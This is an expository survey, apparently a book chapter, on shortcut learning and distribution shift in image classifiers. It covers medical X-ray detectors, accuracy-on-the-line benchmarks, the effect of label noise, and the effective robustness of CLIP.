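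Differences between hospitals in the training data don't explain every drop in performance. A model trained only on NIH images couldn't learn to use the hospital an image came from as a shortcut, yet its AUC still fell from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Mount Sinai's patients were older and mostly inpatients, and its labels counted any report that mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

### COVID-19 detectors

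In 2020 several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of the training sets took all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease perfectly in those sets. Janizek called this worst-case confounding (Allen School, 2021).

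DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 using 408 COVID-19 images, which other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 NIH images. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reported a similar pattern in three detectors published by other groups. All three had AUCs above 0.93 on the benchmark's own test images and did clearly worse on outside and hospital data.

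Simpler models had the same gap, which suggests that the networks' complexity did not cause it. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so disease may have been less visible in those X-rays than in the journal figures. However, the gap remained when the team counted only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

The team then swapped the small text markers that show left and right between one COVID-19 image and one negative image. The swap multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the COVID-19 image. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, no more than four had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the odds.

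DeGrave thought that clinical use of these detectors was rare or nonexistent, according to the Allen School.

### Rules that pass the usual test

These detectors passed the usual test in machine learning, which uses held-out data from the same source as the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies the rules a network might learn by the tests they pass. A rule that only memorises the training examples works on those examples but fails on new ID data. A shortcut also works on new ID data but fails on OOD data. The rule that the developers intended works on all three.

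Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so the network could classify every image correctly by shape, by position or by counting white pixels. It learned position, and when the researchers moved the objects, it did no better than guessing. A larger ID test would not have exposed the problem, because all three rules give the same answers on it. The network's design also mattered. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so it could not have taken this particular shortcut.

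An OOD test exposes only the shortcuts that break on that test's data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-rays had passed through the body, at both old and new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both, a model that has learned to recognise men can use this to predict COVID-19 at both. Some of the performance their detectors kept in Spain may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

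### Why training finds a shortcut when it doesn't need one

The lungs alone gave the pneumonia model an AUC of roughly 0.75 and the hospital added information, so any method that minimises errors on the training data would use both. But networks also take shortcuts when a reliable feature would be enough. Shape is enough to tell cows from camels, yet a network trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand comes to rely on the background. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed that even a linear classifier takes such shortcuts, for two separate reasons.

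Take a classifier with two features:

score = w₁ · shape + w₂ · background

Suppose a classifier separates cows from camels using the animal's shape and the background, and a positive score means cow. Shape is positive for every cow and negative for every camel. The background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. A classifier that used only shape, with the background weight w₂ set to 0, would never be wrong.

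Some animals are harder to recognise by shape than others, and a large group is likelier than a small one to contain a very hard case. Say that the hardest cow on grass has a shape value of 0.5 and the hardest cow on sand a value of 2, with the camels as mirror images. On data like these, gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, eventually approaches the max-margin solution. This is the solution with the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Shape alone would need w₁ = 2, because of the cow at 0.5. With both features the conditions are

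0.5w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1

and the smallest weights that satisfy them are w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.6. As a vector, these have length 1, against 2 for the solution that uses only shape, so the max-margin classifier uses the background. It makes no mistakes in training. But if the hard cow walks onto sand, its score becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the classifier takes it for a camel. It makes the same mistake with every cow on sand whose shape value is below 0.75.

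Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew, and they prove limits on its effect. Let r be the length of the weights needed to classify the minority (cows on sand, camels on grass) from the reliable features alone, divided by the length needed to classify all the data that way. Then

1 − 2√r ≤ w₂ ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example r is 0.25, so w₂ must lie between 0 and 3. This range is wide, but the limits are more informative at the extremes. As the minority's size approaches zero, r approaches 0 and w₂ must be at least about 1. If the minority is as hard to classify as the whole, r is 1 and w₂ cannot be positive.

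The other reason applies even when no group has harder cases. Suppose every cow has a shape value of exactly 1 and every camel −1. The max-margin solution then ignores the background, whatever the proportions, but gradient descent takes extremely long to get there. If the shape weight w₁ and the background weight w₂ both start at zero, the first step moves w₂ 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1) times as far as w₁. After that, w₂ grows until the few exceptions, which by then have larger losses, balance the majority. Under a standard (exponential) loss, w₂ stops at ½ ln(0.9/0.1), or 1.10. From then on the background loses influence only because w₁ keeps growing, and w₁ grows like the logarithm of training time. It takes about 100,000 units of time for w₁ to reach ten times w₂, and 59,000 times as long to reach twenty times w₂.

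This second classifier still gets every animal right on either background. Its leftover weight on the background does harm when the background is more vivid in use than in training, or the shape is less clear. Nagarajan and colleagues call the cause a statistical skew. To test it separately on neural networks, they made two copies of each image, one with an artificial cue that matched its class and one with a cue that contradicted it, and then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the hardest cases, so it adds no geometric skew, but the networks still became less robust to changes in the cue. Collecting more photographs in the same proportions would not change the statistical skew.

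### What the mechanism predicts

Someone who knows which shortcut a model uses can predict that the model will do worse under any change that breaks the link between the shortcut and the right answer. How much worse depends on how heavily the model relies on the shortcut, and that reliance depends on more than how well the shortcut predicts the label.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how often it indicates the right label in training, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. In artificial data, they combined a core feature that was right 90% of the time with a shortcut that was right 85% of the time but 64 times as large in the input. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it more than shallow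 ones. The result carried over to simple pictures in which the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the class. A standard image network relied more on the circle's colour when the circle was four times as large as the square, even if that colour was the less reliable cue.

However, availability is hard to treat as a constant. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the more strongly a shortcut correlates with the label, the higher its measured availability. If the data contain several shortcuts, the measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns later than the others.

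Experiments on text come closer to a rule for predicting which feature a model will learn. Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to separate two kinds of passage that differed in two ways, such as Spanish code and English prose. When they then gave it Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language. They ran 1,326 such tests on pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a strength score, similar to a chess rating. The difference between two scores predicts which feature the model will follow and how firmly. Scores calculated without a given pair still predicted which of its two features the model would follow 92% of the time. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so a classifier meant to detect one of them is especially likely to learn some other feature that happens to accompany it.

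The strengths carry over to new pairs without refitting, but not to a new training method. Strengths measured by adjusting the whole model correlated only weakly with those from a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Which feature the model learned sometimes depended on the pairing. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to distinguish confident, sad passages from hesitant, happy ones learned confidence. The work was exploratory, and the experimenters thought at least one of their conclusions was probably wrong.

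One also has to think of a feature before rating it. Recent work on medical foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad collections of images, suggests that checking what a model's internal representation encodes may not be a reliable way to find the features to rate. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested 11 models for blood-cell images. A simple classifier could identify the scanner almost perfectly from every model's representation, but its accuracy had practically no correlation (−0.09) with how much the model's performance fell on other data sets. All 11 models were so close to perfect on this measure that there was little variation to correlate, which is also a reason it can't serve as a load variable. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that a model may encode the hospital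 or scanner without relying on it. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), researchers looked for the components of a chest X-ray model that detect annotations stamped on the image. They disabled the ones they suspected and found no measurable effect.

### Is "shortcut" only a name for a failure that has already happened?

If researchers call a feature a shortcut only after a model that relies on it has failed, then saying that the model failed because of a shortcut explains nothing. Bell and Wang (2026) give this worry some support in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, a review of 65 papers. Very few of the papers used a causal definition of a spurious correlation. In most, the researchers judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, held on new data, was one a person would use, or did harm. Bell and Wang write that researchers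 typically start to investigate only after a model has failed on a test set.

These standards can conflict. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a drain, so drains are common in X-rays of patients with the condition. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that detects drains may work at every hospital and still be of little use, because it would miss untreated patients. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) recounts that classifiers perform worse on images without drains, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports similar findings for several models pretrained on images paired with text. Whether the drain is a shortcut depends on how the model is used, so the use must be stated before the term can be applied objectively. The drain may be a perfectly good cue for sorting old records,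 but it is a dangerous one in an emergency department.

The best reply to the objection is that researchers have identified a cue, changed it and obtained the result that the mechanism predicts. Zech and colleagues did this with the pneumonia rates, DeGrave and colleagues with the markers, and Nagarajan and colleagues with the duplicated images. These results are good evidence for a failure mechanism. Researchers can also look for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test a data set for one specified cue at a time. Tests with these networks showed that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

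A test that finds no shortcuts rules out only the cues it checked. DeGrave and colleagues expected the Spanish images to be safer for training because they came from one region and one research team, but networks trained on them also performed poorly on images from elsewhere.

Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, helped DeGrave and colleagues find the markers. The maps are much less useful for catching individual errors. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how concentrated each map was on the chest. For one network, more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at NIH, after adjusting for the model's confidence, and with fewer errors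 in Hanoi. Adding the maps to an error detector that already used the model's confidence raised its AUC by at most 0.011.

The same experiment shows that a model can fail at a new hospital without relying on a shortcut. The networks ranked patients nearly as well at Stanford as at NIH, with one network's average AUC falling only from 0.857 to 0.824. They did better in Hanoi, probably because the labels there were cleaner. But a diagnosis also needs a threshold, and Chapagai and colleagues had set theirs on NIH data. With that threshold, the network detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH but less than 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford patients well. This can happen when all the scores at a new hospital shift down together, which keeps the patients in the same order but leaves very few above the threshold.

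## Benchmarks where the line disappears or reverses

Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of tissue, which models must classify as tumour or normal. In the version that most researchers use, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from another. Miller and colleagues found tight lines on many other shifts but none here. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging over repeated training runs did not remove the spread. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), one possible cause is that networks pick up traces of how a hospital stains its slides or collects its samples, which may mislead them at other hospitals.

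Such shortcuts could reverse the line as well as scatter the points. If models differ mainly in how heavily they rely on a shortcut that misleads at the new hospital, the line should slope downward. Large surveys had reported no such slope on real data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argued that the surveys had missed it because of which models they plotted.

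### How the choice of models hides a downward slope

Teney and colleagues started from ten networks that the makers of the Camelyon17 benchmark had trained from different random seeds. They froze each network except for its last layer, then retrained that layer with ten more seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 models. To cover a wider range, they also trained the last layer in sets of 24 copies with an extra term in the loss:

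loss = classification loss + λ Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ

The sum runs over all pairs of copies and all training images. The gradient ∇gᵢ shows which features most affect the output of copy i. If two copies depend on the same features, their gradients point the same way and the penalty is large, so training pushes the copies towards different features. Training with λ = 10 produced another 24,000 models.

For nearly all of the ten networks, ordinary models with slightly higher ID accuracy had slightly lower OOD accuracy. The pattern was much clearer among the diversified models, whose OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then fell as the models fitted the training hospitals more closely. The pattern was more visible for some networks than for others, and even 24,000 models left large parts of the graph empty.

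Teney and colleagues then plotted all ten networks on one graph, using only the ordinary models trained for ten passes. The downward slopes disappeared because differences between the networks hid the trend within each one. The points formed a vertical line, with almost the same ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracies, as an earlier survey had reported for Camelyon17.

Selecting models by ID accuracy has a similar effect. Researchers commonly train several versions of each method, keep the one with the best ID accuracy, and compare the selected models on OOD data. Teney and colleagues cite one benchmark whose makers tuned their methods this way and reported no correlation, but all of the methods scored 98–99% on ID data, a range too narrow to show a slope. When the slope is negative, this practice also discards the models with the best OOD accuracy, because their ID accuracy is below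 the maximum.

Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations of varying strength on four of five data sets other than Camelyon17, using standard training methods and no diversity penalty. One was Waterbirds, in which a picture's background usually but not always matches the kind of bird. There, the training pass with the best ID accuracy clearly did not have the best OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues also found a bell-shaped curve in the plots of an earlier paper whose authors had not mentioned it.

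The trade-off is specific to certain training methods, though. The best published methods for Camelyon17 use knowledge about the task and achieve higher ID and OOD accuracy than all of these models.

### How large a shift has to be

Teney and colleagues also give a small regression model in which a trade-off arises. With one feature of each kind, it is

y = x + e₁ and s = y + αe₂

Here y is the quantity to predict, x is a reliable feature, and s is a spurious feature that follows y with noise. Only α, the size of that noise, changes between training and use. Suppose that x, e₁ and e₂ are independent with variance 1 and that α is 0.5 in training. The best prediction from x alone has a mean squared error of 1, while the best prediction from both features, 0.2x + 0.8s, has an error of 0.2.

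In use, the second formula has an error of 0.04 + 0.64α². If α doubles to 1, the error is 0.68, so the model with the spurious feature is still better. It becomes worse only when α exceeds about 1.22, and at α = 2 its error is 2.6. A moderate shift therefore preserves the ranking even though one model relies on a shortcut, while a larger shift of the same kind reverses it, so a ranking that holds under one shift is only weak evidence about the ranking under a stronger one.

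### Label noise that a model memorises

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2024) describes another way the slope can turn downward. It requires wrong labels in the training data, a model that fits all of them, and many nuisance features, which are unrelated to the task. The features that carry the signal can't predict the wrong labels, so a model that fits every label must use other features to pick out the mislabelled examples. This may barely reduce ID accuracy, but it leaves the model sensitive to changes that should not matter.

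Their theorem is about a linear classifier that answers with the sign of w·x, and about shifts that change only the nuisance features. Let K be the number of nuisance features the model uses. There are three conditions:

- Each of these K features has a weight between τ and M in size.
- On average, the shift pushes against the weights. If νᵢ is the mean change in feature i, then −Σwᵢνᵢ / Σ|wᵢ| is at least γ, which is positive.
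- The model's scores are not too large. No input that it puts in the positive class scores more than τγK.

Under these conditions, the shift flips the answer for any such input with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = K(τγ − C/K)² / (2σ²M²)

C is the highest score among those inputs, and σ measures how much the change in each feature varies. The shift lowers a score by roughly τγK. With 100 nuisance features, weights of 0.1 and γ = 0.25, scores drop by about 2.5. If no score exceeds 2 and σ is 0.2, Γ is about 3.1, and at least 95% of the answers flip. With only 50 such features, scores would drop by about 1.25, and the theorem would give no guarantee.

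More data can make this worse, because a larger training set with the same rate of label errors contains more wrong labels to memorise. Sanyal and colleagues ran a simulation with 300 features, only one of them informative, and gave 20% of the training examples the wrong label. Larger training sets then raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, whereas with correct labels they raised both.

Noise and memorisation break the positive relation only if the shift also opposes what the model has learned. In the simulation, Sanyal and colleagues moved each nuisance feature against the sign of the model's weight, an adversarial shift of the kind that the Gaussian theory of the line excludes. They regard the condition on direction as mild because a shift is unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the weights. But the positive relation returned in their simulation as the angle approached 90 degrees,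 and a random direction among 299 features typically lies only about 3 degrees from perpendicular.

Sanyal and colleagues found that label noise can reverse the line when the data contain a shortcut. They trained networks of many widths to classify handwritten MNIST digits as below 5 or not, continuing until each network fitted every training label. They had flipped some of those labels at random and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. Colour was tied to the label for 35% of the digits in one training group and 70% in the other, but only 10% in the OOD test set, where all labels were correct. When few training labels were wrong, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. At higher noise rates, networks with better ID accuracy had worse OOD accuracy.

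The same happened with the satellite images on which Miller and colleagues had found one of their cleanest lines. Sanyal and colleagues selected training images so that geographic region predicted the label for 90% of them, and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Across some 400 models, those that fitted every training label showed an inverse correlation. Without the wrong labels, the correlation was positive even though region still predicted the label. With the wrong labels but training that stopped before fitting them all, it was positive but weaker. With wrong labels and no link between region and label, there was almost no correlation.

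These comparisons are good evidence that the factors act together, but a noise probability of 0.5 is extreme, and Sanyal and colleagues added the shortcut themselves. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) also find in theory that label noise makes ordinary training more vulnerable to spurious correlations, but they conjecture that the problem may be less pronounced in practice.

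### What a clean line says about shortcuts

Most benchmarks still show a rising line. This may be because harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, or because the test data seldom contain the changes that would expose them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* Domain generalization research tries to train models that work on data from unseen sources, often by stopping them from using spurious features. On many of its benchmarks, however, ordinary training, which uses any feature that helps, often does best. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that most of these benchmarks are misspecified, meaning that they don't test what their users want to test.

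They derive a condition under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that the line disappears when that condition holds. In an earlier version of the argument, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) state such a condition in words. They write that the correlation between the non-causal features and the label must reverse in the OOD data, or its signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. In the regression example above, the signal became sufficiently weak only when the noise grew from 0.5 to more than 1.22.

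A simulation by Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, covers the reversal. They generate outcomes from

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is a cause of y, r is a list of non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. If s is still 1 in the test data, a model that uses all the features beats one that uses only x. If s is −1, it loses. The break-even point is easy to calculate when x and r are independent. The shift adds an error proportional to (1 − s)² to the model with all the features, and leaving out r costs the other model an error proportional to s². These are equal at s = ½, so in this setting the non-causal features remain worth using until they have lost half their effect.

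Machlanski and colleagues use the example to defend a middle position, in which non-causal features can be stable. Symptoms, for instance, don't cause an illness but may predict it well everywhere. Even a correlation that would fail in some conceivable environment may hold in all the environments in a study, in which case a model that ignores it loses accuracy without becoming more robust across them.

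Whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on the question. A hospital can use a benchmark with a clean line to predict which of two models will do better at a similar hospital, whatever features the models rely on, but not to show that they rely on signs of the disease. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Salaudeen says that many benchmarks with a line "cannot be trusted to evaluate models for such safety-critical applications", and gives the example of drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

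The resulting recommendation to prefer benchmarks without a line needs some care. If a harmful shift makes the line disappear, then a strong line is evidence against a harmful shift of that kind in the test set as a whole. But a missing line does not establish that such a shift is present, because the line can also disappear when some classes have only a handful of test images, as with the wildlife cameras, or when the shift is so severe that no model learns anything useful for the new data.

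### A search for images on which better models do worse

A harmful shift might also affect only part of a test set. Teney and colleagues mention an earlier finding that classifiers with higher ID accuracy did worse on a subset of CIFAR images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use an algorithm called OODSelect to look for such subsets systematically.

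They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same ID data and record in a large table whether each model classifies each OOD image correctly. The algorithm then looks for the S images on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy, both after the probit transform. Trying every subset is impossible, so it gives each image a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and minimises

corr(acc_ID, acc_selected) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)²

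by gradient descent. The second term keeps the total weight near S, and most of the weights end up close to 0 or 1. The models and their ID accuracies stay fixed. Only the choice of images changes.

For chest X-rays, the models were trained on four image collections to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and the OOD images came from a fifth. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 OOD images, but −0.60 across the 55,000 that OODSelect chose. For each benchmark, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

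| OOD data | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another collection | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, shifted demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects, another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras at another site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
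| Sketches, after training on other styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Three-quarters of a test set can show the opposite trend from the whole, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of a change. Suppose one model has a higher ID accuracy than another and scores 1 point lower on the 77% but 10 points higher on the remaining 23%. It is then about 1.5 points better overall. The correlation of −0.60 therefore shows that models with higher ID accuracy tend to do worse on these X-rays, but they might do only slightly worse.

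Salaudeen and colleagues also use "accuracy on the line" more loosely than Miller and colleagues did. They count any correlation above 0.3, which corresponds to an R² of 0.09. Even a correlation of 0.86 gives an R² of only 0.74, well below the 0.98 or more of the cleanest lines, so some of the trends that OODSelect decomposes were never precise lines.

A search for reversals will find some by chance, and they can be very strong. If 1,000 models answered 60,000 two-class questions by tossing coins, correctness on about half of the questions would happen to correlate slightly negatively with the models' ID accuracy. Accuracy on those 30,000 questions alone would have a correlation of about −0.97 with ID accuracy. Among 1,000 new coin-tossing models, the correlation on the same questions would be around zero.

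Testing on new models is therefore crucial. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and calculated the final correlation on another. They also tried groups that shared no architectures, so that a family such as the ResNets appeared in only one group. For the chest X-rays, this changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion. Using the models' ranks instead of their exact scores also made little difference, so a few outliers are not responsible for the result.

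In other controls, random subsets of the images kept the strong positive correlation, so reducing the size of the test set does not cause the reversal. On the images that most models got wrong, the correlation was near zero, which suggests that OODSelect does more than collect difficult or randomly mislabelled images. The subsets that OODSelect chose separately at different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance.

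Correlations on the selected images were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00, for models pretrained on captioned images and tested without any training on the benchmark. If the images were simply odd or mislabelled, better models of this kind should have struggled with them too, so the reversal seems to depend on what a model learned from the benchmark's own training data. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that the pretrained models are immune to shortcuts, because either both halves of the benchmark were new to them or they had already seen both.

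These controls make it unlikely that the reversals are due to chance, but they don't show that the cause is always a shortcut. Hospitals that label X-rays by different conventions could produce a similar pattern, since a model that has learned one hospital's convention more exactly will match another hospital's labels less often. In their conference abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues claim only that a positive correlation "can be" the result of pooling different kinds of examples, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

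Salaudeen and colleagues held out models but not images, which leaves a more basic limit for forecasting. OODSelect needs the correct label for every image it sorts, so it can't be used to predict whether the next patient's X-ray belongs to the reversed group. A description of the group would help, but the known differences are small. For example, one category of pleural disease has a prevalence of 68% in a selected group of X-rays and 61% overall. When Salaudeen and colleagues asked language and vision models to describe what set the selected images apart, the models gave inconsistent answers.

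### Checks before deployment

A developer with data from several hospitals can leave out each one in turn, train on the rest, and plot ID against OOD accuracy. Following Teney and colleagues, the developer should include several random seeds and checkpoints from early in training, and plot each starting network separately. A downward or scattered pattern among known hospitals is a clear warning, but a rising line is weaker evidence because the next hospital may differ in another way. In Camelyon17, the reversed subsets differed considerably in size between the two held-out hospitals.

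A developer can also look for some warning signs in the training data by comparing how often each diagnosis occurs at each hospital, having experts relabel a sample to estimate the error rate, and checking whether the model fits every training label, including the wrong ones. If disease rates differ greatly between hospitals, or the model has memorised many errors, choosing the model for its ID accuracy is risky.

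None of this determines the slope at a new hospital, because the condition on spurious features depends on how they relate to the correct labels there. A modest number of labelled cases can be enough to detect a severe drop in accuracy. With 200 images, the standard error of an accuracy estimate is at most 3.5 percentage points, so a model at 50% is easy to tell from one at 95%. Detecting a reversal within an unrecorded subgroup takes far more labelled cases.

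Teney and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Mild shifts produce a rising line, larger ones produce scattered points and then a falling line, and extreme ones produce uniformly poor accuracy. They call this ordering informal, and they give no way to measure the size of a shift separately from the pattern it is supposed to predict. Distance between images predicts the pattern poorly. When Salaudeen and colleagues used a large pretrained model to pick the OOD images farthest from the training images, the correlation often stayed positive and the method missed the reversals. They conclude that distance does not capture the relation between features and labels, which drives the errors.

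Methods that predict a model's OOD accuracy are also less reliable in these cases. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten such methods on 29 OOD data sets, using 1,444 trained models. The methods work on images with synthetic corruptions, which researchers had mostly used to test them, but perform poorly on the more varied natural shifts.

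## Effective robustness and models trained on web data

Where accuracy-on-the-line holds, most changes that improve a model's accuracy on familiar data also improve its accuracy on shifted data. A rise in OOD accuracy therefore doesn't show that a new technique has made a model more robust, since the technique may only have made the model better at the task. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed using the line as a baseline and measuring how far above it a model lies. By this measure, few techniques helped ImageNet models much until researchers trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. Research into why this training helped has since raised doubts about the measure.

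### Two measures of robustness

Let β(x) be the OOD accuracy that the line of baseline models predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

A model on the line has ρ = 0. Relative robustness compares a model f′, trained with some technique meant to make it robust, with the model f that the same training gives without the technique:

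τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f)

A worked example needs a baseline. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted one for ImageNet and its rebuilt version, ImageNet-V2:

logit β(x) = 0.9225 · logit(x) − 0.4896

Here logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches accuracies much as the probit does and fits about equally well. A standard model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet should score 64% on ImageNet-V2. Suppose a robustness technique turns it into a model that scores 60% on ImageNet and 55% on ImageNet-V2. The baseline for 60% is 47.1%, so ρ is high, at 7.9 points. But τ is −9 points, so the original model is still the better choice for classifying the shifted images. If a larger network scores 85% and 75.2%, its τ is 11.2 points but its ρ is zero, because the line predicts the whole gain from the network's ImageNet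 accuracy.

The first case happens in practice. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to withstand adversarial examples on short runs of nearly identical video frames, and counted a model as correct only if it classified every frame in a run correctly. On one such test set, these networks had an average ρ of 6.7 points and an average τ of −8.5 points.

### 204 models, few exceptions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The models included 86 built with a robustness technique, such as training on adversarial examples or distorted images. The tests included artificial distortions and natural shifts, meaning new, unaltered images. One natural test set was ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against random backgrounds.

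Many of the techniques worked against artificial distortions but left models on or near the line for natural shifts. Effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The correlation was −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

The main exceptions were models trained on far more data than the standard 1.2 million ImageNet images. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had a ρ of 2.1 points, several networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5, and one that used 300 million images from a Google collection had 1.1. The accuracy of this last network dropped 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2 instead of the expected 8.6. More data didn't always help, since another network trained on the same Google collection had a ρ of −0.23.

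Results were better on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Some models trained on extra data had a ρ of up to 29.1 points, and a combination of two image-distortion methods reached 11.2 points without extra data. The finding that few techniques help therefore applies mainly to photographs.

The baseline can also have a kink. ImageNet-A contains only images that one particular ResNet-50 got wrong, which makes the baseline bend at that network's accuracy. Weaker models score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for stronger models each extra percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A.

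### CLIP

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions. One network turns images into vectors, and another does the same for text. They are trained with a contrastive loss, which moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP can then classify images without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption such as "a photo of a banana" for each class, and CLIP predicts the class whose caption vector is closest to the image's.

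Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75% across seven natural shifts. The effect is smaller on ImageNet-V2 but still large. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that CLIP loses about 6 points there, half as much as most ImageNet models. The baseline above predicts that a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet will score about 63% on ImageNet-V2. If it scores 69% instead, its ρ is about 6 points, roughly three times the 2.1 points that Taori and colleagues found.

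Radford and colleagues suggested that a zero-shot model can't exploit patterns peculiar to ImageNet because it never trained on ImageNet. They made this claim cautiously because CLIP also differed from earlier models in its data and its use of language. A zero-shot model can still rely on shortcuts that its training data share with the test set.

### Ruling out causes

Fang and colleagues considered five explanations: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions used in training, the captions used as prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss. Size was already an unlikely cause, because training on random subsets of ImageNet or CIFAR-10 only moves models along the line.

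To test the role of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images. They then trained one model on the captions and another on the class labels, using the same images. Both models fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP models. Starting from the text network of a trained CLIP model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

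They also ran the test in the other direction, using 15 million captioned Flickr images from the YFCC collection, where CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone, then gave it class labels for the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. Without a language model, the network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted data, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full captions. Its effective robustness was also similar to CLIP's.

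Prompts made little difference. In more than a hundred trials, some wordings raised ρ, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing random guesses into a model's answers has the same effect. Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone gave little or no effective robustness.

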